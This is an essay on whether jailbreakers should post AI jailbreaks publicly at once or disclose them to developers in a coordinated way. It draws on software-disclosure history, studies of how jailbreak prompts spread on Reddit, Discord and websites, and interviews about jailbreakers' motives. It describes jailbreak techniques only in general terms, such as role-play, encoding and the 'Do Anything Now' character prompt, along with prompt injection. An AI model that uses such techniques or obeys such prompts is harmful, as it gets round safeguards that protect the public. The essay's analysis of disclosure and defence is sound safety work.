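# Immediate public posting of AI jailbreaks and its effect on coordinated disclosure

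## What a jailbreak is, and the ways a flaw can be disclosed

A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get an AI model to produce something its safeguards are meant to block. This may be instructions for a chemical weapon, working malware, or something far milder that the developer, the company that trains the model and serves it to the public, doesn't want it to write. The people who look for jailbreaks, called jailbreakers, are mostly unpaid and work outside the developer. Many of them post a jailbreak on X, Reddit, Discord or GitHub as soon as it works, without telling the developer first. The alternative is often a private reporting programme with a confidentiality agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that many jailbreakers post on X rather than stay silent indefinitely.

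People who find security holes in ordinary software have argued since the early 1990s about whom to tell and when. People now debate whether posting AI jailbreaks immediately does more good or harm, and they take most of their vocabulary from the software debate.

### Safeguards, and what it takes to get past them

A jailbreak may have to get past several layers of safeguards. The first is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Many developers add safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that check user inputs and model outputs and block content they classify as harmful. A further layer is monitoring, in which the developer analyses past use for patterns of misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about the safeguards on one of the company's Claude models, describes this approach as "defense in depth", in which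 no layer is reliable alone but together they make misuse hard. A companion post from Anthropic adds access controls, which limit who can use a model or a capability.

A harmful answer offered as proof that someone has "broken" a model shows that refusal training and any classifiers in the product failed on that occasion. It doesn't show whether the monitoring layer failed, because monitoring happens afterward and can still identify the account.

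Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error, and a minor jailbreak unblocks only those requests. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Developers worry most about this kind because an attacker who has it does not need a new technique for each question.

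Sources differ on how much of a class a technique must unblock to count as universal. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the word for a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the target questions in a domain. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, the nonprofit Gleave runs, requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Screenshots of two or three answers are not enough to show that a technique meets either threshold.

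Universal jailbreaks have become hard to find on the best-defended models. Cunningham and colleagues asked outside testers for a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Against an older set of classifiers, testers found four jailbreaks that drew answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. These took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own count. More than 1,700 hours of testing against the newest system produced none. That result depends on who was testing, though. Participants in the bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, also failed to break an intermediate version, but experts working outside the programme broke it with automated tools and considerable effort.

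Other models cost little to jailbreak. For its July 2026 comparison, FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreaking methods, ran it against four leading models, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each. The toolkit jailbroke Grok 4.5 in every domain tested for $58. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. That doesn't prove the models are safe, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, also records progress, with a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, but the institute has found vulnerabilities in every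 system it has tested. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. So there will be jailbreaks to disclose, and people outside the developer will find some of them.

### Non-disclosure, coordinated disclosure and full disclosure

A person who finds a flaw can handle it in three main ways. Under non-disclosure, the finder and anyone else who knows about the flaw keep it private, sometimes because a contract requires it. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes all the details without waiting for a fix. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes the details after a fix or on an agreed date. The period of secrecy between the report and publication is called the embargo.

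These definitions are slightly simplified from *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American organisation that has passed reports between finders and software companies since 1988. CERT/CC uses the term "responsible" disclosure, with the quotation marks, when the reporter imposes the timetable instead of negotiating it. Coordinated disclosure in the wide sense covers both arrangements. CERT/CC also recognises limited disclosure, in which the finder announces a flaw but withholds the technical details to slow down anyone who wants to exploit it. A jailbreaker who posts a picture of a forbidden answer but keeps the prompt private is practising limited disclosure.

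### How the software world argued it out

*Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, describes the early years of networked computing, when secrecy was the norm. People who found a flaw privately told the vendor, the company responsible for the product. From 1988 they could also tell CERT/CC, which verified the report, alerted the vendor and published the flaw once a fix existed. Because CERT/CC would not publish before then, vendors had little reason to hurry. Some threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many flaws went unfixed for years.

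The mailing list Bugtraq began in 1993 in response to this. Jeremy Rauch, a founder of the company that later hosted it, describes the list in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (1999) as an open forum for "no-holds-barred discussion of security vulnerabilities". Critics predicted that it would arm attackers. Rauch replied that quiet reporting wrongly assumes that the honest reporter is the first to find the flaw and that the flaw stays secret while the vendor works on it. He wrote that attackers had often held an exploit, a working method of attack, for months before any vendor heard of the problem.

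Rauch's full disclosure was milder than the term now suggests. The list encouraged people to notify the vendor before posting, and many waited until the vendor had had a chance to respond. Some subscribers later wanted less restraint. The founders of a rival list, in *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure* (2002), complained that Bugtraq had drifted from its original commitment to immediate and full publication, and offered unmoderated discussion instead. (Bugtraq itself is active again; a security researcher announced its revival in August 2026.)

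CERT/CC relaxed its disclosure policy in October 2000. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced on Bugtraq that the centre would now publish every reported vulnerability after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases. Government Technology reported at the time that the centre still declined to publish exploits.

The best-known attack on full disclosure came a year later, in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) by Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center. Culp discussed five computer worms, including Code Red and Nimda, that had just done billions of dollars of damage. Each worm used a flaw for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and the worms copied the published techniques and in some cases even the file names and code. Culp argued that administrators did not need such instructions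 to protect themselves, any more than a person needs to know how to cause a headache before taking an aspirin.

This is the classic argument against full disclosure, that publication reaches attackers before users are protected. By Culp's own account, vendors had released patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, but few people had installed them. The worms are therefore good evidence that ready-made attack code stays dangerous for as long as anyone remains unpatched, but they show little about the danger of publishing before a fix exists.

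Schneier's reply the following month explained the two camps' disagreement in terms of a graph of danger against time for a single flaw. Danger rises when someone discovers the flaw, rises again as word spreads, and jumps when someone writes a tool that lets unskilled people use it. It falls when the vendor issues a patch, though never to zero. Schneier calls the area under this curve the "window of exposure", and both camps want it small. Supporters of secrecy try to keep the curve low by limiting who knows about the flaw, while supporters of publication accept a higher peak in the hope of getting a patch sooner.

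Schneier favoured publication, making the classic argument that companies ignored private reports until publication forced them to act. A later essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), traces the stages. Researchers first sent details privately, and vendors ignored them. Researchers then announced that a flaw existed without giving details, and vendors called it "theoretical". Vendors acted only when researchers published the full details. Schneier attributes this to economics, since a flaw mostly hurts the vendor's customers. The vendor therefore treats it as a public-relations problem, and researchers have to create bad publicity to get it fixed. Private reporting with a deadline became workable only because vendors knew researchers would publish if they did nothing, and Schneier expects it to keep working only while full disclosure remains a threat.

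In his 2001 essay, Schneier agrees with Culp more than the essay's reputation suggests. He favours giving the vendor a few weeks' notice and calls distributing easy-to-use exploits irresponsible and possibly criminal. He also opposes publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when nobody can easily fix them and exploiting them would do serious harm. A jailbreaker who cites Schneier in support of posting a working prompt for weapons instructions would have to explain why none of these three positions counts against it.

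Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, made the threat of publication routine. Its researchers had previously let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team now gives vendors 90 days. If a fix comes out in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later. Otherwise it publishes them at the deadline, with up to 14 days' grace for a patch that is nearly ready. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days. Since July 2025 the team has also been trying out a public notice, about a week after each report, that names the vendor, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) presents it as a step towards transparency.

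The deadlines seem to work. Between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025, the team reported 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period, or 96.9% in total. These are Google's own figures, and few reporters have as much influence as Google. The team acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that came without a deadline. A hobbyist who reports a jailbreak may not get the same attention by setting one.

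Project Zero's defence of publishing the few unfixed flaws is also harder to apply to AI. Project Zero typically releases one part of a longer attack, and an attacker would need considerable skill to build the rest. A jailbreak that consists of text to copy and paste can be used as published, so in Schneier's terms it is closer to a finished exploit than to a bug report.

### What coordinated disclosure needs in order to work

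Coordinated disclosure is now official advice. In July 2026 the American signals-intelligence agency NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and Japanese and Dutch bodies published guidance on how to set up a programme for it (NSA, 2026). But the practice developed around software, and it depends on three conditions that software usually meets.

Coordinated disclosure requires an identifiable party able to fix the flaw. For a bug in one program, that party is the vendor. When many products share a component, several vendors have to act, which is why CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the process as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until nobody is left. A jailbreak may not meet this requirement, for two reasons. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) argues that weaknesses in AI are generally not tied to one model and that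 it is unclear who owns them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) also reports that 36% of the 264 AI vendors surveyed offer no channel for reports.

An embargo also helps only if the fix ends the exposure. This is easier for a model that runs on its developer's own servers than it was for the software of 2001, because the developer can change the model for everyone at once instead of relying on users to install a patch. When Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also stops more harmless coding requests. A fix may still leave users exposed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in an early study that fixes for machine-learning systems often close the hole only in part and make the system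 worse or more expensive to run. How far that holds today is in dispute. Google has said that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", while Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

Finally, the flaw has to stay secret until the fix is out. Rauch objected to quiet reporting on this ground in 1999, and Project Zero refuses most requests to share its reports with third parties because it has seen leaks when more people knew. This caution conflicts with the need to tell every affected company, especially when a technique works on many developers' models. A jailbreak may not stay secret because someone else can easily find it independently. Some of the jailbreaks that worked in FAR.AI's tests used building blocks from public forums and code repositories, of a kind that FAR.AI says anyone could find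 in about fifteen minutes of searching.

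## How jailbreaks are found, posted and passed on

People had posted the building blocks that FAR.AI found on public forums. Jailbreaks often start with private trial and error. The jailbreaker may then share the result in a Discord channel, post it on X or Reddit, and add it to a collection on GitHub or a prompt-sharing website. Many jailbreaks skip some of these steps, and some stay in the first channel for months.

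### From private trial to launch-day post

Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous jailbreaker known for breaking new models soon after release, described the private stage of finding a jailbreak in an interview with VentureBeat (2024). Pliny first checks whether a model will play a role, how it writes poems and songs, whether it can translate or decode text, and what its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) might contain. Pliny uses the answers to find ways to disguise a request that the safeguards would block if stated plainly.

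Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast interview with Pliny and a collaborator called John V, divides jailbreaks into "hard" and "soft". A hard jailbreak is a single text that the user pastes in, while a soft one is a conversation that approaches the forbidden subject over several turns. Hard jailbreaks are easier to pass on because other people can reuse the text unchanged, whereas steering a conversation takes some skill.

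Pliny often posts within hours of a launch. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and at 2:29 p.m. Pliny posted a complete working prompt on X. Anyone could paste it into ChatGPT until OpenAI blocked it. VentureBeat's examples of its output were explicit song lyrics and an attempted diagnosis from an X-ray. ChatGPT normally refused both, so this was a jailbreak, but such mild examples don't show whether the prompt would have produced usable instructions for a weapon.

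The pattern recurred in August 2025 with GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Anyone can download the model, so OpenAI cannot recall or patch the copies. OpenAI launched it alongside a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks. Pliny, who calls public jailbreaking a public service, posted a jailbreak on X on 6 August instead of submitting it to the challenge. Dataconomy (2025) noted that this probably affected Pliny's eligibility.

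### What a post gives away

Posts that announce a jailbreak vary in what they release, and many contain only screenshots of the model's output. Even if the images are genuine, readers can't tell how many attempts the jailbreak took, what came earlier in the conversation, or whether the dangerous-looking instructions are correct. They also can't reuse the jailbreak, and the developer learns that a vulnerability exists but not what it is.

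Other people post only a general description of the method, for example that it relies on role-play or encoded text, and keep the wording private. An experienced jailbreaker may be able to rebuild the prompt from that description, but a newcomer usually can't.

The GPT-4o post released the full prompt. Only the full prompt lets outsiders check the claim without the poster's help, and it gives the developer an exact example to defend against. It also gives everyone else a working jailbreak. Posters who want strangers to believe them therefore have a reason to choose the most dangerous form of release.

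A prompt can also remain available after the post that announced it is gone, because Pliny keeps a public repository of prompt templates that people can use without having seen the original announcement. According to Latent Space, a string of characters from these prompts is now so deeply embedded in models' weights that it appears in WhatsApp messages without anyone asking for it. If that is right, deleting the posts would not remove every trace of them.

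On some websites, including the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT, users began to combine a jailbreak with a model and offer the two as a ready-made service, so visitors didn't have to paste in a prompt. This corresponds to the point in Schneier's graph of danger against time when somebody writes a tool that unskilled people can use.

### How prompts travelled in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed record of jailbreaks moving between platforms, though it is now three years old. It covers 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. The researchers identified 1,405 of them, or about 9%, as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' own labels, such as a "Jailbreak" tag on a post.

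Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each. The most active account shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, and soon moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models. A developer that wants jailbreakers to report privately can get to know the people behind these 28 accounts. The other account owners are harder to reach, since most posted only once and may never have thought they had anything to disclose.

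Because so many posters were amateurs, readers needed some way to tell which prompts worked, and people often discussed this in the comments. JailbreakChat, a website run by Alex Albert, let visitors add their own jailbreaks, try other people's, and vote them up or down according to how well they worked (Fortune, 2023). This saved newcomers the trouble of sorting good prompts from bad ones. Albert collected prompts from Reddit and other forums, contributed some of his own, and sent out a newsletter that he said had several thousand followers. Shen and colleagues found only 79 jailbreaks on the site, which stopped updating after May 2023.

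To follow how prompts spread, the researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similarity of wording and found 131 groups. About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts. These groups averaged two accounts, two sources and 42 days of activity, while the 11 larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. The researchers suggest that users spread the prompts that work and let the rest disappear.

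Their own tests fit that explanation only loosely. They gave GPT-3.5 a set of forbidden questions with each jailbreak and counted how often the model answered. Prompts from the large groups succeeded 69% of the time. A random sample of 129 prompts from the small groups succeeded 64% of the time, and 16 of those prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time, so a jailbreak that hardly anyone has shared may be as effective as a famous one. Half of the 16 came from Discord.

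The largest groups of jailbreak prompts generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord. The original "Do Anything Now" prompt, which tells ChatGPT to play a character without rules, appeared in a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord channels about a month later. Websites usually came last, with an average lag of 23 days. This order changed during the year. From September, websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreak prompts each month, and two of the large groups appeared only on FlowGPT. The 23-day average comes from a short period, so it would be a mistake to plan an embargo around it now.

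Prompts in one group spread much more slowly, taking 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers labelled this group "Anarchy" because its prompts push the model towards unethical answers. In comments on Discord, they found people explicitly asking others not to share the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. They conclude that the delay may have been deliberate.

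This is only one of 11 groups, but the researchers found their Discord servers through a public directory and looked at the 20 largest results, so they could not see small or private servers. How common this kind of secrecy was in 2023 is therefore unknown, and the data would tend to understate it.

Public posting is thus one of several norms, even among people who share jailbreaks freely with each other. Critics of immediate posting usually compare it with a private report to the developer. The members who kept the "Anarchy" prompts on Discord instead shared a working jailbreak among themselves and tried to keep the developer from noticing it. Compared with that, a post on X at least lets the developer know that a problem exists.

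Publication did not bring quick fixes in 2023. The researchers tested the large groups' prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The success rate was 69% on the March version and still 67% on the June version, by which time many of the prompts had been public for months. It fell to 10% on the November version, but the best prompt still worked 48% of the time, and adding typing errors to a tenth of its words raised this to 86%. The next year, Pliny similarly claimed to VentureBeat that none of Pliny's jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, and that a few retries or a couple of changed words would make one work again.

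The researchers also reported their findings privately, to OpenAI, three other developers and FlowGPT. By the time they submitted the paper, only one of the five, the research group LMSYS, had acknowledged the report.

### Discord's jailbreaking servers

Discord suits this work because members can try a prompt, discuss the result and adjust it in the same conversation. Pliny's server, BASI, is the best-known example. VentureBeat dates its founding to May 2023, although a year later Pliny told the outlet that they had started jailbreaking only about nine months earlier. Pliny says the server began with a handful of friends from Twitter who challenged each other to extract the hidden instructions from customised versions of ChatGPT.

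One jailbreaking server on Discord had 53,359 members in May 2026, with about 6,000 online, according to Discord's own directory. Latent Space had earlier put its membership at 40,000. A second server in the directory that advertises jailbreaking had almost 14,000 members. Membership figures are a better measure of the audience for jailbreaks than of the number of people who contribute them. In 2023 the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members, but Shen and colleagues found jailbreak prompts from only 183 accounts there.

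Pliny and John V also belong to BT6, a 28-person group that admits new members based on skill and integrity. Latent Space describes the group as uninterested in any work whose data it can't release openly. Discord has therefore hosted both people who asked each other to keep prompts off public platforms and people who refuse work they can't publish, so a developer can't tell which kind of group it is dealing with just from knowing that a jailbreak came from Discord.

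Shen and colleagues gathered their prompts after the fact, whereas Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, tried to monitor the communities in real time. Between January and May 2025, their software checked Reddit, GitHub, Discord, X and security forums every hour. It first filtered posts using a list of 127 security terms, then used a language model to judge whether the remaining posts were relevant. This produced 352 candidates, of which 198 distinct prompts remained after the researchers removed unreadable files and near-duplicates.

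Of the 198 prompts, the software collected 85 (42.9%) from Discord, 62 from Reddit, 36 from GitHub and 15 from the security forums. This is decent evidence that a lot of jailbreaking happens on Discord. The paper's discussion describes the Discord share as jailbreaks "first-seen" there, but the figure is weak evidence that jailbreaks start there, because the study took a snapshot and did not follow prompts from one platform to another. The counts also depend on where the software looked. The three Reddit forums the paper names do not include r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the one devoted to the subject, and none of the prompts is credited to X, even though X was on the list of platforms and is where Pliny makes launch-day announcements.

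The researchers then tested the prompts on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran each prompt in 71 altered forms, including translations, encodings, role-play framings and emotional appeals. The overall success rate was 2.0%, ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Prompts from Discord succeeded slightly more often (2.8%) than those from Reddit (2.1%) or GitHub (1.3%).

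These low rates may understate how well community jailbreaks still work. Each rate is an average over every combination of prompt and alteration, and some alterations may well have spoiled a prompt that worked as posted. An attacker needs only one combination that succeeds, so a more useful number would be the share of the 198 prompts that worked in at least one form. That share could be high or low when the average is 2%. Another 45% of the replies were ambiguous or partly compliant, and the researchers did not count these as successes. The paper also reports success rates of 11% for low-risk prompts and 17% for moderate-risk prompts in a smaller set of tests, which are hard to reconcile with 2% overall.

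Shen's 69% and the later 2% come from studies that chose and altered their prompts differently, so the drop does not measure how much models improved between 2023 and 2025. Models probably did improve somewhat, since the older prompts became much less effective on a single model in November 2023.

Prompts also seem to transfer less well between models than they used to. In 2023 the best prompts written for ChatGPT succeeded at least 91% of the time on four models from other organisations. In the 2025 tests only about a sixth of the alterations had a success rate above 2% on more than one family of models. If that holds more widely, a typical post exposes only one developer's models, so there are fewer companies to notify. Coordination would matter most for the jailbreaks that work on several developers' models.

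Gasmi and colleagues scored each prompt's risk from 0 to 100, and none scored above 47. They infer that people keep the most serious jailbreaks in private or criminal circles. This is a guess, because their software collected only from public English-language forums, but the people who tried to keep the "Anarchy" prompts on Discord did something similar on a small scale.

### The Reddit ban and where people went

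On 18 December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, one of the main public venues for jailbreaks, which had grown to more than 229,000 members. The technology site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported the same day that the community got no warning and that a notice on the forum's page cited Rule 8 of Reddit's site-wide rules, which prohibits interfering with the normal use of Reddit. It is not obvious how prompts aimed at other companies' chatbots would do that. Some users speculated that the ban had to do with Reddit's data agreements with AI companies, but PiunikaWeb offers no evidence for this.

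WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*, published later that month, described a thread on the forum in which users exchanged tips for getting Google's Gemini to make revealing pictures of women. One person posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked for a version in a bikini, and someone supplied it. Reddit removed the request and the fake image after WIRED asked about them, and a spokesperson said that Reddit's rules prohibit intimate images made without consent. WIRED also attributes the forum's ban to the "don't break the site" rule, and does not connect the ban to these images.

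The thread shows that a forum for jailbreaks serves people with different aims. The person who asked for the bikini picture wanted the picture and had no finding to report to Google or anyone else. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that make sexual images of real people without their consent, found jailbreaks used for the same purpose. On 4chan, an anonymous message board, jailbroken general-purpose models were a prominent topic, along with altered models that anyone can download. On Reddit, most of the sharing the study observed was advertising for commercial tools. A better reporting channel would change little for people who want a jailbreak only for what it produces.

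PiunikaWeb reports, without giving numbers, that displaced users began filling up Discord servers after the ban and that some moved their prompts to decentralised platforms, which no single company controls. URLert, a service that checks websites for threats, lists one replacement forum with nearly the same name, whose address was registered on 20 December, two days after the ban. It runs on Lemmy, software for hosting independent discussion sites. URLert describes its traffic as low and ranks it at about 1.8 millionth among websites, so most of the banned forum's 229,000 members evidently did not move there. BASI's growth to more than 53,000 members is consistent with a move to Discord, though a popular server might have grown that much anyway.

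If the active members did mostly move to Discord, the ban made jailbreaks harder for developers to find. Anyone, including a developer's staff, could read and search the Reddit forum, but they have to find and join a Discord server before they can read it. The ban also made jailbreaks harder for casual users to come across, which may outweigh the loss to developers, though neither effect has been measured.

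X changed its rules at almost the same time. Pliny noticed that new terms of service, due to take effect on 15 January 2026, prohibited jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override safety controls, and that X could close the accounts of people who broke them. PiunikaWeb does not say whether the terms cover posts about another company's model or only attempts to jailbreak X's own services. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, writing later in 2026, still describe X as the place where many jailbreakers publish, so PiunikaWeb was premature in declaring the "jailbreaking free-for-all" over.

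## The reasons jailbreakers give for publishing at once

Jailbreakers who post at once give reasons that range from free speech to simple enjoyment. Some are reasons for announcing that a model's safeguards fail, which takes only a screenshot or a general description. Others are reasons for releasing the prompt for anyone to use. Pliny, who has explained the practice in several interviews, tends to defend both together. The two should be considered separately because a working prompt is far more useful to an attacker than the news that one exists.

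### Curiosity, fun and reputation

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is a detailed study of jailbreakers' motives, based on video interviews with 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, the first two months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included students, software engineers, an artist, employees of Microsoft and Google, and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Of the twelve people the researchers approached who were not men, four agreed to talk.

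The interviewers kept their questions flexible and asked people to share their screens and attack a model live. They then labelled more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts and sorted the labels into themes, a method called grounded theory. This method is good for identifying motives but poor for measuring how common each one is, so the researchers give only rough proportions, using "most" to mean more than half.

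Most interviewees attacked models for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Another described getting stuck for an hour or two on something they hadn't really meant to try. Many also worried about what the technology might do, and some had professional reasons, including one who said "I want somebody to hire me to do this". When the researchers asked about other rewards, many mentioned credit from peers or attention on social media. One had posted ChatGPT's version of the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw it. A former improv comedian said that publishing something and then playing with the people who responded was part of the game.

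The study was likely to find harmless motives, because the researchers recruited people who posted openly and made the absence of malice part of their definition of the activity. They could not learn from this group why other jailbreakers keep quiet, and they acknowledged that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them.

Ordinary users try to jailbreak chatbots too. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. About a quarter had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find something out. But the survey covered people's reasons for trying, not for publishing. It was also poorly suited to detecting political protest, because the researchers started with two possible motives in the questionnaire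 and added a third, testing boundaries, after a trial run.

People jailbreak models because they enjoy it, but that doesn't justify exposing strangers to a risk. Jailbreakers can fairly reply that unpaid testers need some reward, and that a developer who wants private reports has to offer something to replace the attention they get from posting publicly.

Jailbreakers have to release different amounts to get that attention. The *Canterbury Tales* post needed only the model's output. Somebody who wants recognition for skill has a harder time, since other jailbreakers may not believe a screenshot, and credit usually goes to whoever is first. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025), a machine-made podcast transcript, Pliny says that every model so far has been jailbroken on "day one". A jailbreaker who waits 90 days for a fix may well see someone else post the same thing first.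 This is a reason to announce quickly, but the announcement can leave out the prompt. The jailbreaker could post a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the prompt but doesn't reveal it, and use it later to prove that they had the prompt.

### Protest against content rules

In 2024 Pliny told VentureBeat, "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," and said a new jailbreak felt like a "personal victory" over a developer's resources and researchers. By December 2025 Pliny's complaint was more political, telling TWiT that developers see themselves as the arbiters of what is acceptable, and even "of morality itself". A contributor to the forum thread *SN1011, jailbreaking AI and the real danger of AI* calls jailbreaking an act of "civil disobedience" and argues that the meaning of words like "harmful" and "misinformation" depends on who is judging.

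Jailbreakers are easy to sympathise with when the forbidden request is mild. Pliny lists humour, songs, and medical and financial analysis among what jailbreaks unlock. Several of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed doubted that offensive language, which attracted most of the press coverage, was the most serious harm. One granted that such language mattered commercially, for instance to a company that wanted a customer-service bot.

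Calling the rules censorship is harder to justify. A company that declines to write something leaves the customer free to write it, and American courts hold that the constitutional right to free speech restricts the government rather than private firms. The forum contributor partly concedes the legal point by hoping that people's interpretation of the Constitution will grow.

Pliny has a better answer, based on scale. Pliny estimates that more than a billion people use these systems. People increasingly consult them when making decisions, so a private rule about what a model may say can affect the public much as a law would. Pliny therefore collects and publishes system prompts, and compares them to the ingredients list on food.

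That is a good argument for openness about the rules but a weaker one for releasing jailbreaks, because a protester can show that a rule is silly by posting a screenshot of the refusal. Publishing the prompt also lets everyone else get around the rule. This may be a reasonable protest when a narrow jailbreak produces rude song lyrics, but a universal jailbreak may also lift the restrictions on weapons, and the protester then has to defend that too.

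### Freedom of information

Pliny also appeals to an old hacker slogan, telling TWiT that "information wants to be free and it probably should be in most cases". The forum contributor makes the related argument that the crime lies in the malicious use of information, not in the information itself.

Pliny bases a practical programme on this, called "danger research". Pliny wants people to explore everything a model can do as quickly as possible, including things they would rather not find, and wants society to then reduce the harm in the physical world. For example, governments already restrict purchases of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant used to make methamphetamine. Pliny thinks such controls will do more good than trying to stop chatbots from giving the recipe.

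Pliny conceded that there are "maybe a few exceptions" to the slogan but did not name any in the interview. The dispute is mostly about those exceptions. If some information should stay restricted, someone has to decide which, and Pliny doesn't trust developers to do it. But a jailbreaker who posts a universal prompt makes that decision for everyone, and treats none of the information it unlocks as an exception.

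Controls on materials are a real alternative to model safeguards for drugs, and the two can work together. The controls do much less about malware, because a person can write and use it without buying anything a shop could refuse to sell. On malware, Pliny argued instead that attackers can get what they need from open-weight models.

The belief that information should be free is a reason to publish a jailbreak prompt, but not to publish it immediately. A prompt released after three months still becomes public, so someone who holds this belief could accept an embargo with a firm end date much more easily than a permanent confidentiality agreement.

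### Warning the public and pressing developers

Some early jailbreakers wanted to warn people against false confidence. One told Inie and colleagues that people should not believe that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had the technology under control, and that the models would "break down immediately" against anyone clever who tried to defeat them. Another was concerned about prompt injection, in which untrusted text in a model's input overrides the product developer's instructions. Nobody had a fix, so he thought it important to tell people "that this attack exists" and that there were some applications they shouldn't build.

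A company deciding whether to build something needs to know that the attack works, but it doesn't need the exact prompt. However, the second interviewee's experience also suggests that leaving out the prompt gives limited protection when an attack is simple. Someone had shown him a website that generated illustrated stories for children, and he explained prompt injection to them without trying it on the site himself. They tried it, and the site began to produce pictures of people being beheaded.

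A warning without details is easy to dismiss. Schneier recalled that software vendors used to dismiss such warnings, and an AI developer could dismiss a screenshot just as easily. An independent tester can solve much of this problem by confirming the jailbreak and publishing the result. FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 showed how weak the safeguards were without giving readers a usable prompt.

Pliny also claims a benefit for developers. Pliny thinks responsible red teaming, meaning attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is the best chance of discovering harmful flaws and patching them "before they get out of hand". This fits poorly with Pliny's other aims, because patching a published jailbreak strengthens a model's guardrails. In the same interview with VentureBeat, Pliny calls guardrails "relatively fruitless endeavors" and hopes people will realise that it would be better to remove the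 "chains" from AI.

Pliny later told TWiT that some companies had trained their models on large amounts of data based on Pliny's inputs and outputs, and that those models had become a little harder to jailbreak with a single prompt. If that is right, published prompts probably do help some developers. A private report would give a developer the same example, but publication adds pressure to use it.

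The pressure may not work well. To Pliny's surprise, many techniques still worked a year after release, and an old template sometimes worked on another company's new model with a couple of words changed. Either the developers could not fix the problem or the publicity did not make them try hard enough. If they could not fix it, pressure could not have helped, though the public has even more reason to want a warning.

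### The claim that a published prompt adds little danger

Jailbreakers also argue that publication makes little difference to attackers. Pliny says a serious attacker whose jailbreak stopped working would switch to an open-weight model and train it for the malicious task. Pliny adds that it might be "a different story" if the leading developers were far ahead of open-weight models.

This concession counts against launch-day posting in particular. A new model is likely to be furthest ahead of the downloadable alternatives on the day it comes out, which is when Pliny likes to post. By Pliny's reasoning, jailbreakers should wait longer to publish a jailbreak for a model that is well ahead than for one that attackers could easily replace.

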